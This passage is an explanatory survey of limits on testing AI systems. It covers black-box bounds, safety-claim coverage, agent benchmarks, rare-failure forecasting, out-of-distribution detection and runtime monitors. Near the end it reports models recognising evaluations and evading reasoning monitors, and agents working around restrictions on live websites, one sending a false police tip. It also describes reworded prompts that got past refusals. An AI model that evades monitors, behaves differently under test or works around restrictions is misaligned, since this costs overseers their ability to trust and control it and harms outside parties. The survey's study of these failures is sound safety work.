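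In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (February 2026), Srivastava calculates how badly such a shift can mislead a tester who sees only inputs and outputs. One example is a self-driving car that is rarely tested in snow but whose owner drives only in a snowy region. Let ε be the share of snowy scenes in testing, δ their share in use, and L the difference between the car's average loss in snow and elsewhere, on a scale from 0 to 1. If loss means a collision, L is the difference between the two collision rates.

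The argument involves two imaginary cars. One drives equally well everywhere, and the other behaves identically except in snow, where it drives worse. The tester has to estimate the risk in use without knowing which car is on the track.

1. The chance that m randomly chosen tests include no snow is (1 − ε)^m. Both cars then produce the same record.
2. In use, the risks of the two cars differ by at least δL.
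3. Any estimate lies closer to one of the two risks than to the other, or exactly between them. If it lies on the wrong side of the midpoint, or on it, it is off by at least δL/2.
4. With identical records, the tester can do no better than toss a coin, and lands on the wrong side half the time.

Multiplying these together gives the bound. For at least one of the two cars, the tester's average error is at least

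(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose one test in 1,000 is in snow (ε = 0.001), the owner drives only in snow (δ = 1), and the worse car collides in half of its snowy encounters but never elsewhere (L = 0.5). After 100 tests, the average error is at least 11 percentage points. This lower bound falls to 4.6 points after 1,000 tests and to 0.6 points after 3,000. The bound can understate the error, because it counts a wrong guess as an error of δL/2 when it can be as large as δL.

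Srivastava also works out how many random tests it takes to meet snow at all. To do so with probability at least 1 − η, it is enough to run

ln(1/η) / ε

tests. With ε = 0.001, a 95 per cent chance of at least one snowy test takes 2,996 tests and a 99 per cent chance takes 4,606. This is the 3/n rule read backwards, since n tests without snow limit the share of snow in testing to about 3/n. The theorem presents the number as a requirement, but the proof only shows that it is sufficient, and the exact minimum for 95 per cent is 2,995.

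A single test in snow is sure to tell the two cars apart only if they always behave differently in snow, as the main theorem assumes. If the worse car fails in only half of its snowy tests, the team needs about 6,000 random tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. Anyone forecasting how often a language model will produce a rare harmful output has the same difficulty.

A team that knows about snow can deliberately test in it, making ε as large as it likes and avoiding the bound. Srivastava therefore proves another bound for testers who choose each test in the light of earlier results. The proof scatters the dangerous inputs over the input space without any pattern, so every new test has the same small chance ε of hitting one, however the tester chooses it. The average error is then at least (εL/4)(1 − mε) in the worst case. This bound contains ε in place of δ because inputs scattered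 in this way are, on average, as rare in use as in testing.

All of these are worst-case bounds. They apply to models built to be as hard to test as possible, and Srivastava says they do not imply that typical trained models behave like this. A real pedestrian detector with a weakness in snow would probably also do badly in sleet or against a white wall, and a team that noticed those failures would have a reason to test it in snow before customers drove in those conditions.

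## Language models and agents, whose operating domain is open

The braking team could describe a street by ten conditions because people know roughly what changes from one street scene to the next. Suppose the makers also use a language model to answer emails from car owners. The team could draw up a second table, with factors such as language, topic, length and tone. But an email can contain any text, and the team has no theory of which differences between emails affect the model's answer. Changing a few words may change the answer.

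The makers then connect the model to tools, so that it can look up service records, order parts and book workshop appointments. Engineers call a language model that uses tools like this an agent. One email can now set off a long series of actions, each affected by the result of the one before. With ten possible actions at each of 40 steps, there are 10^40 possible sequences. Agents that fix faults in software often take more than 40 steps, as Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*.

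Grouping similar actions into classes and testing one from each is also riskier than grouping levels of light or speed. Richard and colleagues imagine a military planning agent that proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit that screens the main force, an hour before that force goes into action. Both are unit reassignments, so a tester who tries one case per class might try only the harmless one.

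The test oracle is also harder to define. Several replies to an email can be equally acceptable, and Huo and colleagues point out that acceptability may depend on who is asking. An agent can also reach the right result in the wrong way, for instance by booking the correct appointment after sending the owner's address to a stranger, so testers have to judge the whole sequence of steps as well as the outcome. Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough. Because there is no natural list of conditions to test, researchers have measured coverage against other lists.

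### Coverage of published safety claims

Developers of major models publish system cards, which describe how a model behaves and how they tested it. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante et al., 2026) treats these documents as specifications. It collects 56 claims about self-harm, violence and bias from the system cards of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Outsiders could check only 29 claims by sending prompts and reading the replies. Most of the other 27 concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that outsiders cannot repeat.

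Moshood and colleagues then looked for relevant prompts in SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse. The 97 prompts they selected related to 17 of the 29 claims. Even a perfect score on these prompts would provide no evidence for or against the other 12.

Both models refused more than 95 per cent of the original prompts. A program then reworded the prompts, and the researchers sent 1,836 new versions to each model. Automatic classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original but seemed to comply with a reworded version. Human reviewers confirmed only 19. In about half of the flagged cases the rewording had changed the intent of the request, and in many others the model had not really complied.

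The 19 cases contradict six of the nine claims that the researchers could test by looking for refusals. They make up only about 0.6 per cent of the reworded prompts whose originals the model had refused. A single counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a model always refuses, but these results are consistent with a claim that it refuses 99 per cent of such requests. The number of failures may be higher, because nobody reviewed the replies that the classifiers had labelled as refusals.

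Whether an output contradicts a claim also depends a lot on how people read the claim. One of the six claims, that the model "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs", comes from a passage about Claude's results on a question-answering test of bias. The researchers counted a list of slurs, given in reply to a very different kind of request, as a counterexample. Three people judged whether a change from refusal to compliance would count against each claim. Their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement.

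### Coverage of unsafe tool use

An agent can pass a safety benchmark and still fail in situations that the benchmark leaves out. In March 2026, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, tried to measure how much three such benchmarks miss. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model turns each case in a benchmark into a rule that would prevent the unsafe action, such as a rule to confirm the recipient before sending money.
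2. The researchers reduce these rules to a short list.
3. A language model invents new tasks for the same tools. The imagined users are mostly ordinary people with no bad intentions.
4. The agent attempts the new tasks with the rules added to its instructions. If it still acts unsafely, the case counts as uncovered, because nothing in the benchmark led to a rule that prevents it.

In one uncovered case, an agent replied to the correct invoice email but copied the payment link from a different, possibly malicious message. The table gives the range of uncovered shares across the environments tested, including email, health and travel.

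| Model behind the agent | Environments | Lowest share uncovered | Highest share uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 12.8% | 78.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12 | 5.6% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10.2% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 6.6% | 13.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5 | 10.8% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 19.8% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 19.6% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 | 27.8% | 46.4% |

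The paper's main claim is that benchmarks leave more than 20 per cent of unsafe patterns uncovered. That holds in 19 of the 36 combinations of environment and model in the first three rows, and in none for GPT-5. The share depends on the agent as well as the benchmark, because a stronger model can apply a rule to situations the rule does not mention. The percentages are not failure rates in ordinary use, since the new tasks are designed to provoke failures.

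Another language model judged which actions were unsafe. It was right about 91.5 per cent of the time in earlier tests, so its errors could account for much of the figures for GPT-5. When Chen and colleagues switched to a different judge, the uncovered share changed by up to 11 percentage points. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent.

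In two environments, Chen and colleagues recalculated the uncovered share after every ten new tasks, up to 100. It rose at first and then levelled off. Unlike a count of different unsafe patterns, which can only grow as tests accumulate, a share rises only if later tasks go worse than earlier ones, by chance or because they are harder. The plateau therefore does not mean that the search had found nearly all the unsafe patterns, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that it does.

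### Coverage of the code around the model

Every agent also contains conventional software, called the harness, which passes text and commands between the model and its tools. Code coverage is informative about a harness, though it reveals little about a neural network. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined the developers' own tests for ten popular open-source agents, concentrating on code that handles the model's output. On average, the tests ran 44 per cent of that code's lines and took 41 per cent of its branches, the alternative paths at each decision. Line coverage ranged from 5 per cent for RD-Agent to 93 per cent for Kimi Code.

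A test can run a line of code without finding a bug in it, so Xiong and colleagues also inserted artificial faults, and the tests caught about a third of them. They then sampled 700 decisions in the code and found that the tests had never reached half of them. Coverage was best where the possible values were limited. The tests tried every outcome for 43 per cent of the decisions about tool commands, which have a fixed format, but for only 18 per cent of those about free text from the model.

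Xiong and colleagues built a test generator that found 122 bugs in these agents, 88 of them previously unknown. But tests of a harness normally replace the language model with prepared replies. Even full coverage would only show how the harness handles those replies, and the real model may produce others.

### Replies that vary from run to run

A language model usually chooses each token at random, according to probabilities it has calculated, so a prompt that has produced an acceptable reply can produce an unacceptable one when it is repeated. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five fairly small models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the questions. When it chose tokens at random and answered each question 10,000 times, it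 gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

An automatic judge that flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag about 63 per cent of the questions even if every reply were harmless. But such errors are unlikely to explain most of the increase, because the actual judge flagged only 17.9 per cent of the questions for another model, Olmo 3 7B, after the same number of replies. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent changes of wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A single reply to one version of a question is therefore very weak evidence.

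Variation also makes it hard to tell whether an update has made an agent worse. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes adding a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. By Bhardwaj's calculation, a team needs about 100 runs per scenario for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point fall in the success rate. With 50 scenarios and complex runs that cost 5 to 15 dollars each, one check costs 25,000 to 75,000 dollars. A hundred runs are enough to detect a fall from 90 to 80 per cent if the team already knows the old rate precisely, but if it has to measure both versions, it needs a little over 200 runs of each.

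In Bhardwaj's experiments, stopping as soon as the results were clear reduced the number of runs by 78 per cent. Those runs cost about 3 cents each on average, so the agents' tasks were probably much simpler than the ones in the cost estimate. Developers do not always make enough runs. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

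### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A developer might test a model on a thousand prompts and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the worst behaviour in a large deployment from a test in which nothing went wrong. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they used its Claude models. Their method relies on differences in how close prompts come to causing a failure. A prompt that produces a bad reply once in 10,000 tries will probably look harmless in a test, but it is a worse sign than one that does so once in a million.

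1. For each test prompt, the researchers measure the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. They convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and plot ln S(ψ) against ψ, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect roughly a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.
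4. They extend the line to the point where S = 1/n. The riskiest of n prompts should have a score of about −(ln n + b)/a.

If p is written as a power of ten, a straight line means that the size of the exponent shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a probability of at least 10^−6, and the riskiest has a probability of 10^−4. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and the forecast divides it by 1.5 again for each further tenfold increase in prompts.

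| Number of prompts | Probability for the riskiest prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6, or 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 10^−4, or 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.67, or 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.78, or 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−1.19, or 6.5% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 prompts to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of cases. Over a wider range of test sizes, the figure was 72 per cent. The average error there was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecast was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method based on the average prompt. In most of these experiments, p was the probability of one particular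 sentence or keyword, which takes less computation to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer.

The method assumes that prompts in testing and in use come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt and users find new applications. They checked forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. A company that extrapolates from a thousand prompts to a billion relies on the trend staying linear over a millionfold increase.

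In later work, Angell and colleagues report accurate predictions of average and worst-case harm on new questions, using extreme value theory and direct estimates of the probability of a harmful answer. But Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. They used it to predict the probability that a reply to a real user prompt marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, their forecast for the worst of 2,050 prompts, based on 250 prompts, was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

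Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to two assumptions, either of which may be false. One is that the line stays straight beyond the tested range, and the other is that the test includes the rare kind of prompt that causes the worst failures. If one prompt in 100,000 is of that kind, a test of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none, and the line will describe only the other kinds. This is the problem of missing mass again, and fitting a better curve to the same points cannot solve it.

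They therefore propose changing the model. In training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and adjust the model to make the forecast from the test to the deployment more accurate. This reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, and by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. The approach requires a large training set that already contains the rare kinds of task, so it does not help with kinds that nobody has collected.

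Small samples can also give misleading estimates of extremes. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured how quickly very toxic replies become rarer as toxicity increases. This measure differed by 0.28 between a model and a slightly perturbed version of it with 2,000 prompts per condition, but by 0.009 with 30,000. The smaller sample had passed a standard check of how well the curve fitted the data. Zhou did not test the method of Jones and colleagues, but similar caution should apply to a line fitted through ten points.

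### Predicting success on new tasks

Another approach is to try to supply the list of factors that text lacks. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) described the general idea of measuring what a task demands and what a system can do, then predicting success from the two. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) turned this into a procedure with ADeLe, a set of test questions, each rated on 18 scales for the knowledge and thinking it requires. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the set contains 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks.

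To assess a new model, researchers run it on these questions and plot its success against the level of demand on each scale, which gives a profile of its abilities. They can then train a small predictive model, called an assessor, on the ratings and results. For a new task, a language model rates the demands and the assessor predicts whether the tested model will succeed. The braking makers' team could rate a batch of owners' emails and identify the ones that probably exceed the model's abilities before it answers any.

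The predictions were better than those of assessors that worked from the text itself, especially for tasks and benchmarks new to the assessor. This matters because the questions cannot cover every combination of levels. Even with only two levels per scale, 18 scales would give 262,144 combinations, 16 times the number of questions. The assessor has to fill the gaps, as a surrogate model does for the braking system. No one seems to have checked these predictions independently yet, as Schwarzer and Niekum did for the rare-behaviour forecasts. A profile of abilities also describes only what a model can do, and a model that can write a good answer may still do something it should not.

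### Being in a test as a condition

All test runs differ from ordinary use in that they are tests. This hardly matters for the braking car, as long as the dummy looks like a person on camera. But engineers can design a system to behave differently when tested. US regulators announced in 2015 that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and to limit their emissions fully only during those tests. A language model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, since invented tasks often look artificial.

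OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports more signs that the model recognised it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These signs do not prove that it would have behaved differently in use. But if its behaviour does depend on recognising a test, running more tests it can recognise will not reveal the difference or reduce the worst-case error in Srivastava's bound.

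Testers can treat whether a model recognises a test as a factor with two levels, and compare the model's behaviour on obviously artificial tasks with its behaviour on tasks copied from real use. They can never be quite sure that the model has not recognised the copied tasks as tests, because it might do so without writing anything that shows it.

Testers can also make the opposite mistake of treating something as only a test when it affects the outside world. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as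 spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

The evaluators had apparently not planned for an agent that encounters a restriction while it has access to a live website. Each condition is ordinary by itself, so the combination resembles a corner case in driving. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but makes the evaluations less like real use. If customers' agents still have internet access, more of their behaviour on live websites will remain unknown.

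### Giving an agent a narrower role

If nobody can list everything an agent might meet, its makers can restrict what it is for and what it can do. Richard and colleagues propose this for military command after reviewing 240 documented testing practices. They conclude that the evidence cannot support broad claims about how an agent will behave, but that narrower claims may be possible as methods mature. They base their proposal on the operational design domain used in automated driving. The makers would declare a role, such as advising or planning, and the circumstances in which the agent may perform it. Testers would then sample from those circumstances and report how much of the declared range they covered.

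The makers of the email agent could allow it just three actions: looking up a service record, booking an appointment and passing the email to a member of staff. If the agent takes at most four actions per email, there are 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 possible sequences, and the team can test every one. The team can also put a conventional program between the model and the tools to block forbidden actions, such as booking an appointment for a car the sender does not own. Testers can check this program as they would any other hand-written rule.

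The emails can still contain anything, so the team cannot test every email that might lead to each sequence. The restriction limits the harm that an unexpected email can cause through the tools, but the agent can still send a harmful reply, such as one telling an owner to keep driving with faulty brakes. To prevent this, the makers would have to restrict the replies as well, perhaps to a set of approved texts, and would then lose much of the reason for using a language model.

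Each restriction makes the agent less useful. The narrow version cannot order a part or look up a recall announced that morning, and staff have to deal with every email outside its scope. In military command, the role itself is hard to define in advance. Richard and colleagues point out that road types and weather are fairly easy to list, whereas an opponent will deliberately create situations that nobody listed. They have not tested their proposal on a real system.

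Memory presents a similar choice. One of their imaginary agents tracks ships and passes its picture of the sea, including its own earlier guesses, from one watch to the next. What it remembers changes how it behaves, so after a few weeks it is no longer quite the system the testers examined, even though nobody has altered the software. Freezing its memory would keep the test results valid, but the officer starting a new watch would lose the up-to-date picture the agent is there to provide.

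## Acting on the map when the system is in use

Whether a system brakes a car or answers emails, its testers eventually have to hand their results to people who did not watch the tests and who will decide where customers may use it. The Department of Defense advises developers to settle before deployment how much risk they will tolerate and what behaviour they will accept, and to keep detailed records of test procedures, data and measurements. For the invented braking system, part of the record might look like this at the end of September:

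| Conditions | Region | Evidence | Tested | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk, dry asphalt, 30 km/h, the other seven conditions as listed in the test plan | known-acceptable | 500 track runs, no collisions; failure rate at most 0.6%, with 95% confidence | June, detector version 1 | permitted |
| Unlit road, dark clothing | known-unacceptable | 100 track runs, 30 collisions | July, version 1 | not permitted on unlit roads |
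| Fog | unknown | 10 track runs, no collisions; failure rate could be as high as 26% | September, version 1 | not permitted |
| Full sun, 40 and 50 km/h | unknown | no runs, because the long straight was under repair | – | under supervision |
| Snow | unknown | no runs, because track work ran from May to September | – | not permitted before winter tests |

The permission in the last column depends on both the evidence and what the car can control. Every collision in the row for unlit roads involved a pedestrian in dark clothing, but the car cannot control what pedestrians wear, so the makers have to exclude unlit roads altogether.

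A reviewer should first check whether any row claims more than its tests support. A first row shortened to "dusk", for example, would also cover cobbles, rain and 50 km/h, which the 500 runs did not include. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, recommend looking for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a customer's collision at dusk. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim, such as the dummy having worn the same coat in all 500 runs. They also suggest trying to refute the claim by building a counter-case. If the team cannot answer a doubt, it should leave the doubt in the record.

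### Forbid, supervise or enter step by step

The makers can forbid use of the system in an unknown condition. This needs no further tests, and it is a good choice if the system can recognise the condition and stopping is safe. But the condition stays unknown, because nobody gathers evidence about it. If the system only backs up a human driver, forbidding its use may also lead to deaths. On the unlit road the car still stopped in time in 70 of 100 runs, whereas with the system off it would have stopped only if the driver braked. The case for forbidding use is stronger if drivers have come to rely on the system, or if it might brake hard for no reason.

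A supervised system can stay in use and produce evidence, but the supervisor needs time to act. At 50 km/h, the car covers 13.9 metres per second. The hand-written program brakes when the pedestrian is 1.5 seconds away, or 20.8 metres, and the car needs 13.8 metres to stop. A driver who waits to see whether the system brakes has 7 metres, or half a second, to notice that it hasn't and press the pedal. Few people could do that reliably. The driver has to brake without waiting for the system, and the car can record whether the system would have braked in time.

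Flight testers take a third approach. They work in steps to expand an aircraft's flight envelope, the range of speeds and altitudes at which pilots may fly it. For example, NASA's X-59, a research aircraft designed to fly faster than sound without a loud boom, reached Mach 0.95 (95 per cent of the speed of sound) at 43,000 feet in 15 flights before anyone tried to go faster (Tech Times, *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban*, 2026). The first supersonic flight came next, as Chemello reported on 10 June in *Watch NASA Inch Closer To Its Sonic Thump Theory* (2026). On 12 June the aircraft flew at Mach 1.4 and 55,000 feet, the conditions of its planned mission (Aviation Week, *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’*, 2026).

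Aircraft engineers can predict from theory how the loads and vibrations should change at the next step. If the measurements differ from the prediction, they stop before the pilot goes any faster. The braking team has no such theory for its detector, which could work well at 20 km/h and then fail suddenly at 30 with little warning. The team can still start with the tests in which a failure would do the least harm. In snow, it could start at 10 km/h and allow the next speed only after 299 clean runs. Reaching 50 km/h this way would take 1,495 runs, or about 25 hours, for one combination of the other conditions. The team should also repeat some slower runs, since several autopilots in earlier tests passed hard situations and failed easier ones.

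The Department of Defense proposes a similar approach called task-based certification. Evaluators first certify a system for a few tasks and add more as it matures, much as people earn qualifications in stages. They withhold certification for any task in which the system has not proved trustworthy enough. The Department warns that realistic scenarios and suitable measures are hard to design, and that judging complex decisions can be subjective.

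Stepwise entry works best for conditions with a natural order, such as speed or depth of snow. Nobody can plan stepwise entry into a condition that nobody has thought of, so the system itself would have to detect it.

### Checks on measurable conditions

The simplest check compares a sensor reading with the permitted range. A photocell can detect darkness, and a thermometer can warn of ice. Bloomfield and colleagues call such checks environment monitors. They distinguish them from health monitors, which track the internal state of the learned component, and behaviour monitors, which check its inputs and outputs against known limits.

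A car can also check combinations. Lanus and Freeman, in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (2025), propose estimating the operating envelope from the combinations in the training data, and checking during use whether the system is leaving it. The braking car could store the tested pairs of levels and look up the current ones. A complete scene contains 45 pairs, but if the car can independently measure only light, weather and speed, it can check only three. Estimates of clothing contrast or of how much of a pedestrian is hidden would have to come from the camera and the detector, which are the parts in doubt.

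How often such a check goes wrong depends mainly on the sensor, and the team can measure that against a reference instrument. Figures for complete systems are scarcer. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that a check against satellite positioning could remove 80 per cent of false traffic-light detections, but they offer this figure as plausible, not measured. The check misses every condition outside the list, such as a yellow raincoat, because no photocell or thermometer will react to it.

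### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Researchers therefore also try to detect inputs that differ from the training data, which they call out-of-distribution inputs. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, describe a method called PLUM for object detectors. It works as follows:

1. The detector draws a box around an object. PLUM takes the numbers that describe the contents of the box from a layer deep inside the network.
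2. It measures how far these numbers lie from the average for each familiar class, giving less weight to differences that are common among familiar objects.
3. It compares the smallest of these distances with those of familiar objects in boxes of similar size that also touch, or also do not touch, the edge of the picture.
4. If fewer than 5 per cent of those familiar objects lie as far out, it raises an alarm.

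The third step matters because small or cut-off objects look odd even when they are familiar. With one threshold for all boxes, the false-alarm rate on driving pictures ranged from 0 to 36.6 per cent, depending on the box's size and position. PLUM kept it between 2.6 and 5.8 per cent.

A simpler approach is abstention, in which the system gives no answer when its confidence is low. The usual measure of confidence is the probability the network assigns to the class it ranks highest. The table compares the methods on a detector trained on driving pictures, with thresholds set to give 5 per cent false alarms. The unfamiliar objects came from two general picture collections, MS-COCO and OpenImages.

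| Method | Missed, MS-COCO | Missed, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention at low confidence | 81% | 79% |
| Distance to the nearest familiar examples | 43% | 39% |
| SAFE, a small extra network | 24% | 14% |
| PLUM | 24% | 14% |

Abstention caught only about one unfamiliar object in five, because networks often assign high confidence to kinds of object that were not in their training data. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a detector trained without giraffes labelled one as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. PLUM gave the giraffe a rank of 0.002, far below the alarm level of 0.05. But it missed a zebra, which looked too much like a horse.

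Other confidence measures have the same weakness. Bloomfield and colleagues describe one that slightly alters the most influential parts of an input many times and counts how often the answer stays the same. This can reveal an uncertain answer about a familiar object, but a network may label every altered copy of the giraffe a horse. Abstaining therefore helps more with ambiguous inputs than with unfamiliar ones.

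Even the best figures in the table are optimistic for the braking team, because they cover only objects the detector had already drawn a box around. If the detector overlooks a person lying in the road, there is no box to examine and no alarm. The results also vary with the detector's training. With a detector trained on a general collection of everyday pictures, PLUM missed 44 per cent of the MS-COCO objects and 29 per cent of the OpenImages objects.

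### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the braking team had a much better detector of unfamiliar inputs, which missed only 5 per cent of them and raised false alarms on 5 per cent of familiar ones. Suppose also that 1 per cent of inputs are unfamiliar, close to the missing mass that the team estimated from its driving record. Out of 100,000 inputs:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
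| Unfamiliar | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Familiar | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,900 | 94,100 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,900 alarms, 4,950 (about 84 per cent) are false. Familiar inputs outnumber unfamiliar ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them can produce more alarms than all the unfamiliar inputs. With the 24 per cent miss rate in the table of methods, 87 per cent of alarms would be false. With abstention, which has a miss rate of 81 per cent, about 96 per cent would be false.

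The alarms are still informative. Among inputs without an alarm, only 50 in 94,100 are unfamiliar, so the share of unfamiliar inputs falls from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent. But five out of six alarms are false, so the car's response has to be acceptable even when it is unnecessary. The car could slow down a little and save the picture for the engineers, but it should not make an emergency stop in traffic. If the camera delivered ten pictures a second and the car checked each one separately, it would get a false alarm every two seconds. Requiring several alarms in a row would help only to a limited extent, because the next picture usually resembles the one that caused the false alarm and can cause another.

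The team could raise the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, but then it would miss more unfamiliar inputs. A better detection method can reduce both kinds of error, though how far it can reduce them is partly a mathematical question.

### When detection cannot be learned

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied a learner that sees only familiar examples and must then sort a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They call detection learnable if a single procedure can get as close as desired to the lowest achievable error with enough examples. The procedure must do this at a guaranteed rate for every pairing of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

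Fang and colleagues' first impossibility result concerns overlap, where the same input can occur in both the familiar and the unfamiliar group. Suppose a dim outline in fog is sometimes a pedestrian, which is familiar, and sometimes a statue, which is not. The answer that causes the fewest errors depends on how common statues are, and a system cannot learn that from pictures of pedestrians, however many it has. They prove that, under mild conditions on the available classifiers, detection is not learnable when there is overlap, so no procedure works for all possible pairings of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

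Detection can be impossible to learn even without overlap. Training examples show which group an input belongs to only at the points they cover, so an input that falls between them might belong to either group. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility theorem for classifiers of limited flexibility (finite VC dimension), provided that the learner could flag any given input and that some available classifier accepts infinitely many inputs. For standard fully connected networks, they show that detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but learning could require examples of nearly all possible pictures. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), adapts the theory to the measures that researchers commonly use to evaluate detectors.

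Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found that detection can succeed in more cases under added assumptions. If every unfamiliar input lies further than some known distance τ from every familiar one, the learner can accept anything within τ of a training example and flag everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as more examples fill the gaps. If the familiar inputs also occupy a region of limited size, the learner can calculate in advance how many examples it needs. That number can rise steeply with the number of dimensions, much like the number of tests in a grid. They also show that without the distance τ, detection can remain unlearnable even when no guaranteed rate of learning is required, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

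PLUM's results still stand, but these theorems explain why a low miss rate on giraffes does not guarantee a low miss rate on the next unfamiliar kind, which may resemble the training data more closely. Fang and colleagues conclude that people should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. The braking team would have to test its alarm on the unfamiliar things it expects to matter on streets, and accept that the result might not hold for others.

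### A simple backup that takes over

An alarm must trigger a response to protect anyone. The Department of Defense recommends runtime assurance, which it describes as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous system. The wrapper monitors the system while it runs and can steer it into a fail-safe condition. Zheng and colleagues build on an older design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, which combines a capable learned controller, a monitor, a simple backup controller that engineers have verified as safe, and a mechanism that connects them. The mechanism can switch control to the backup, or act as a shield that blocks individual actions and leaves the learned controller in charge. The program that stopped the email agent from booking appointments for other people's cars was a shield of this kind.

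The backup can be much less capable than the learned controller. A driverless car's backup might only brake in a straight line, and a drone's might hover. Engineers can analyse such behaviour with the methods they use for ordinary machines, so the learned part can be useful without anyone having to prove it correct. The Department adds that a wrapper also lets testers explore more aggressively, because it can rescue the vehicle when an experiment goes wrong.

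The hard part is deciding when to switch, because the monitor has to act while the backup can still prevent the accident. From 50 km/h, a car that stops in 14 metres on a dry road needs 24 metres if it can slow by only 4 metres per second squared, and 96 metres on ice, at 1 metre per second squared. A monitor set for a dry road would switch more than 80 metres too late on ice. Other conditions matter besides speed and grip, and the Department warns that working out a safety boundary with many dimensions, and checking it in real time, is a significant challenge. A boundary found by search, like that of Sharifi and colleagues, would be only as precise as the simulations behind it.

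Switching early is safer for each manoeuvre, but Bloomfield and colleagues point out that triggering a recovery action too often makes the learned component less effective and reduces confidence in the system's stability. They also warn about shared causes of failure. For example, a wet lens can impair both the monitor and the detector if they use the same camera. Some errors stay inside the permitted limits, so a monitor that only checks limits will miss them.

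Zheng and colleagues set out a research agenda and give no failure rate for the whole arrangement, but the alarm figures allow a rough estimate. If the backup acts only on PLUM's alarm, even a perfect backup would not act on 14 to 24 per cent of the unfamiliar objects in the driving benchmark. A radar that brakes for any solid obstacle would not depend on that alarm, but it would have to avoid braking for road signs.

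### What a change does to the map

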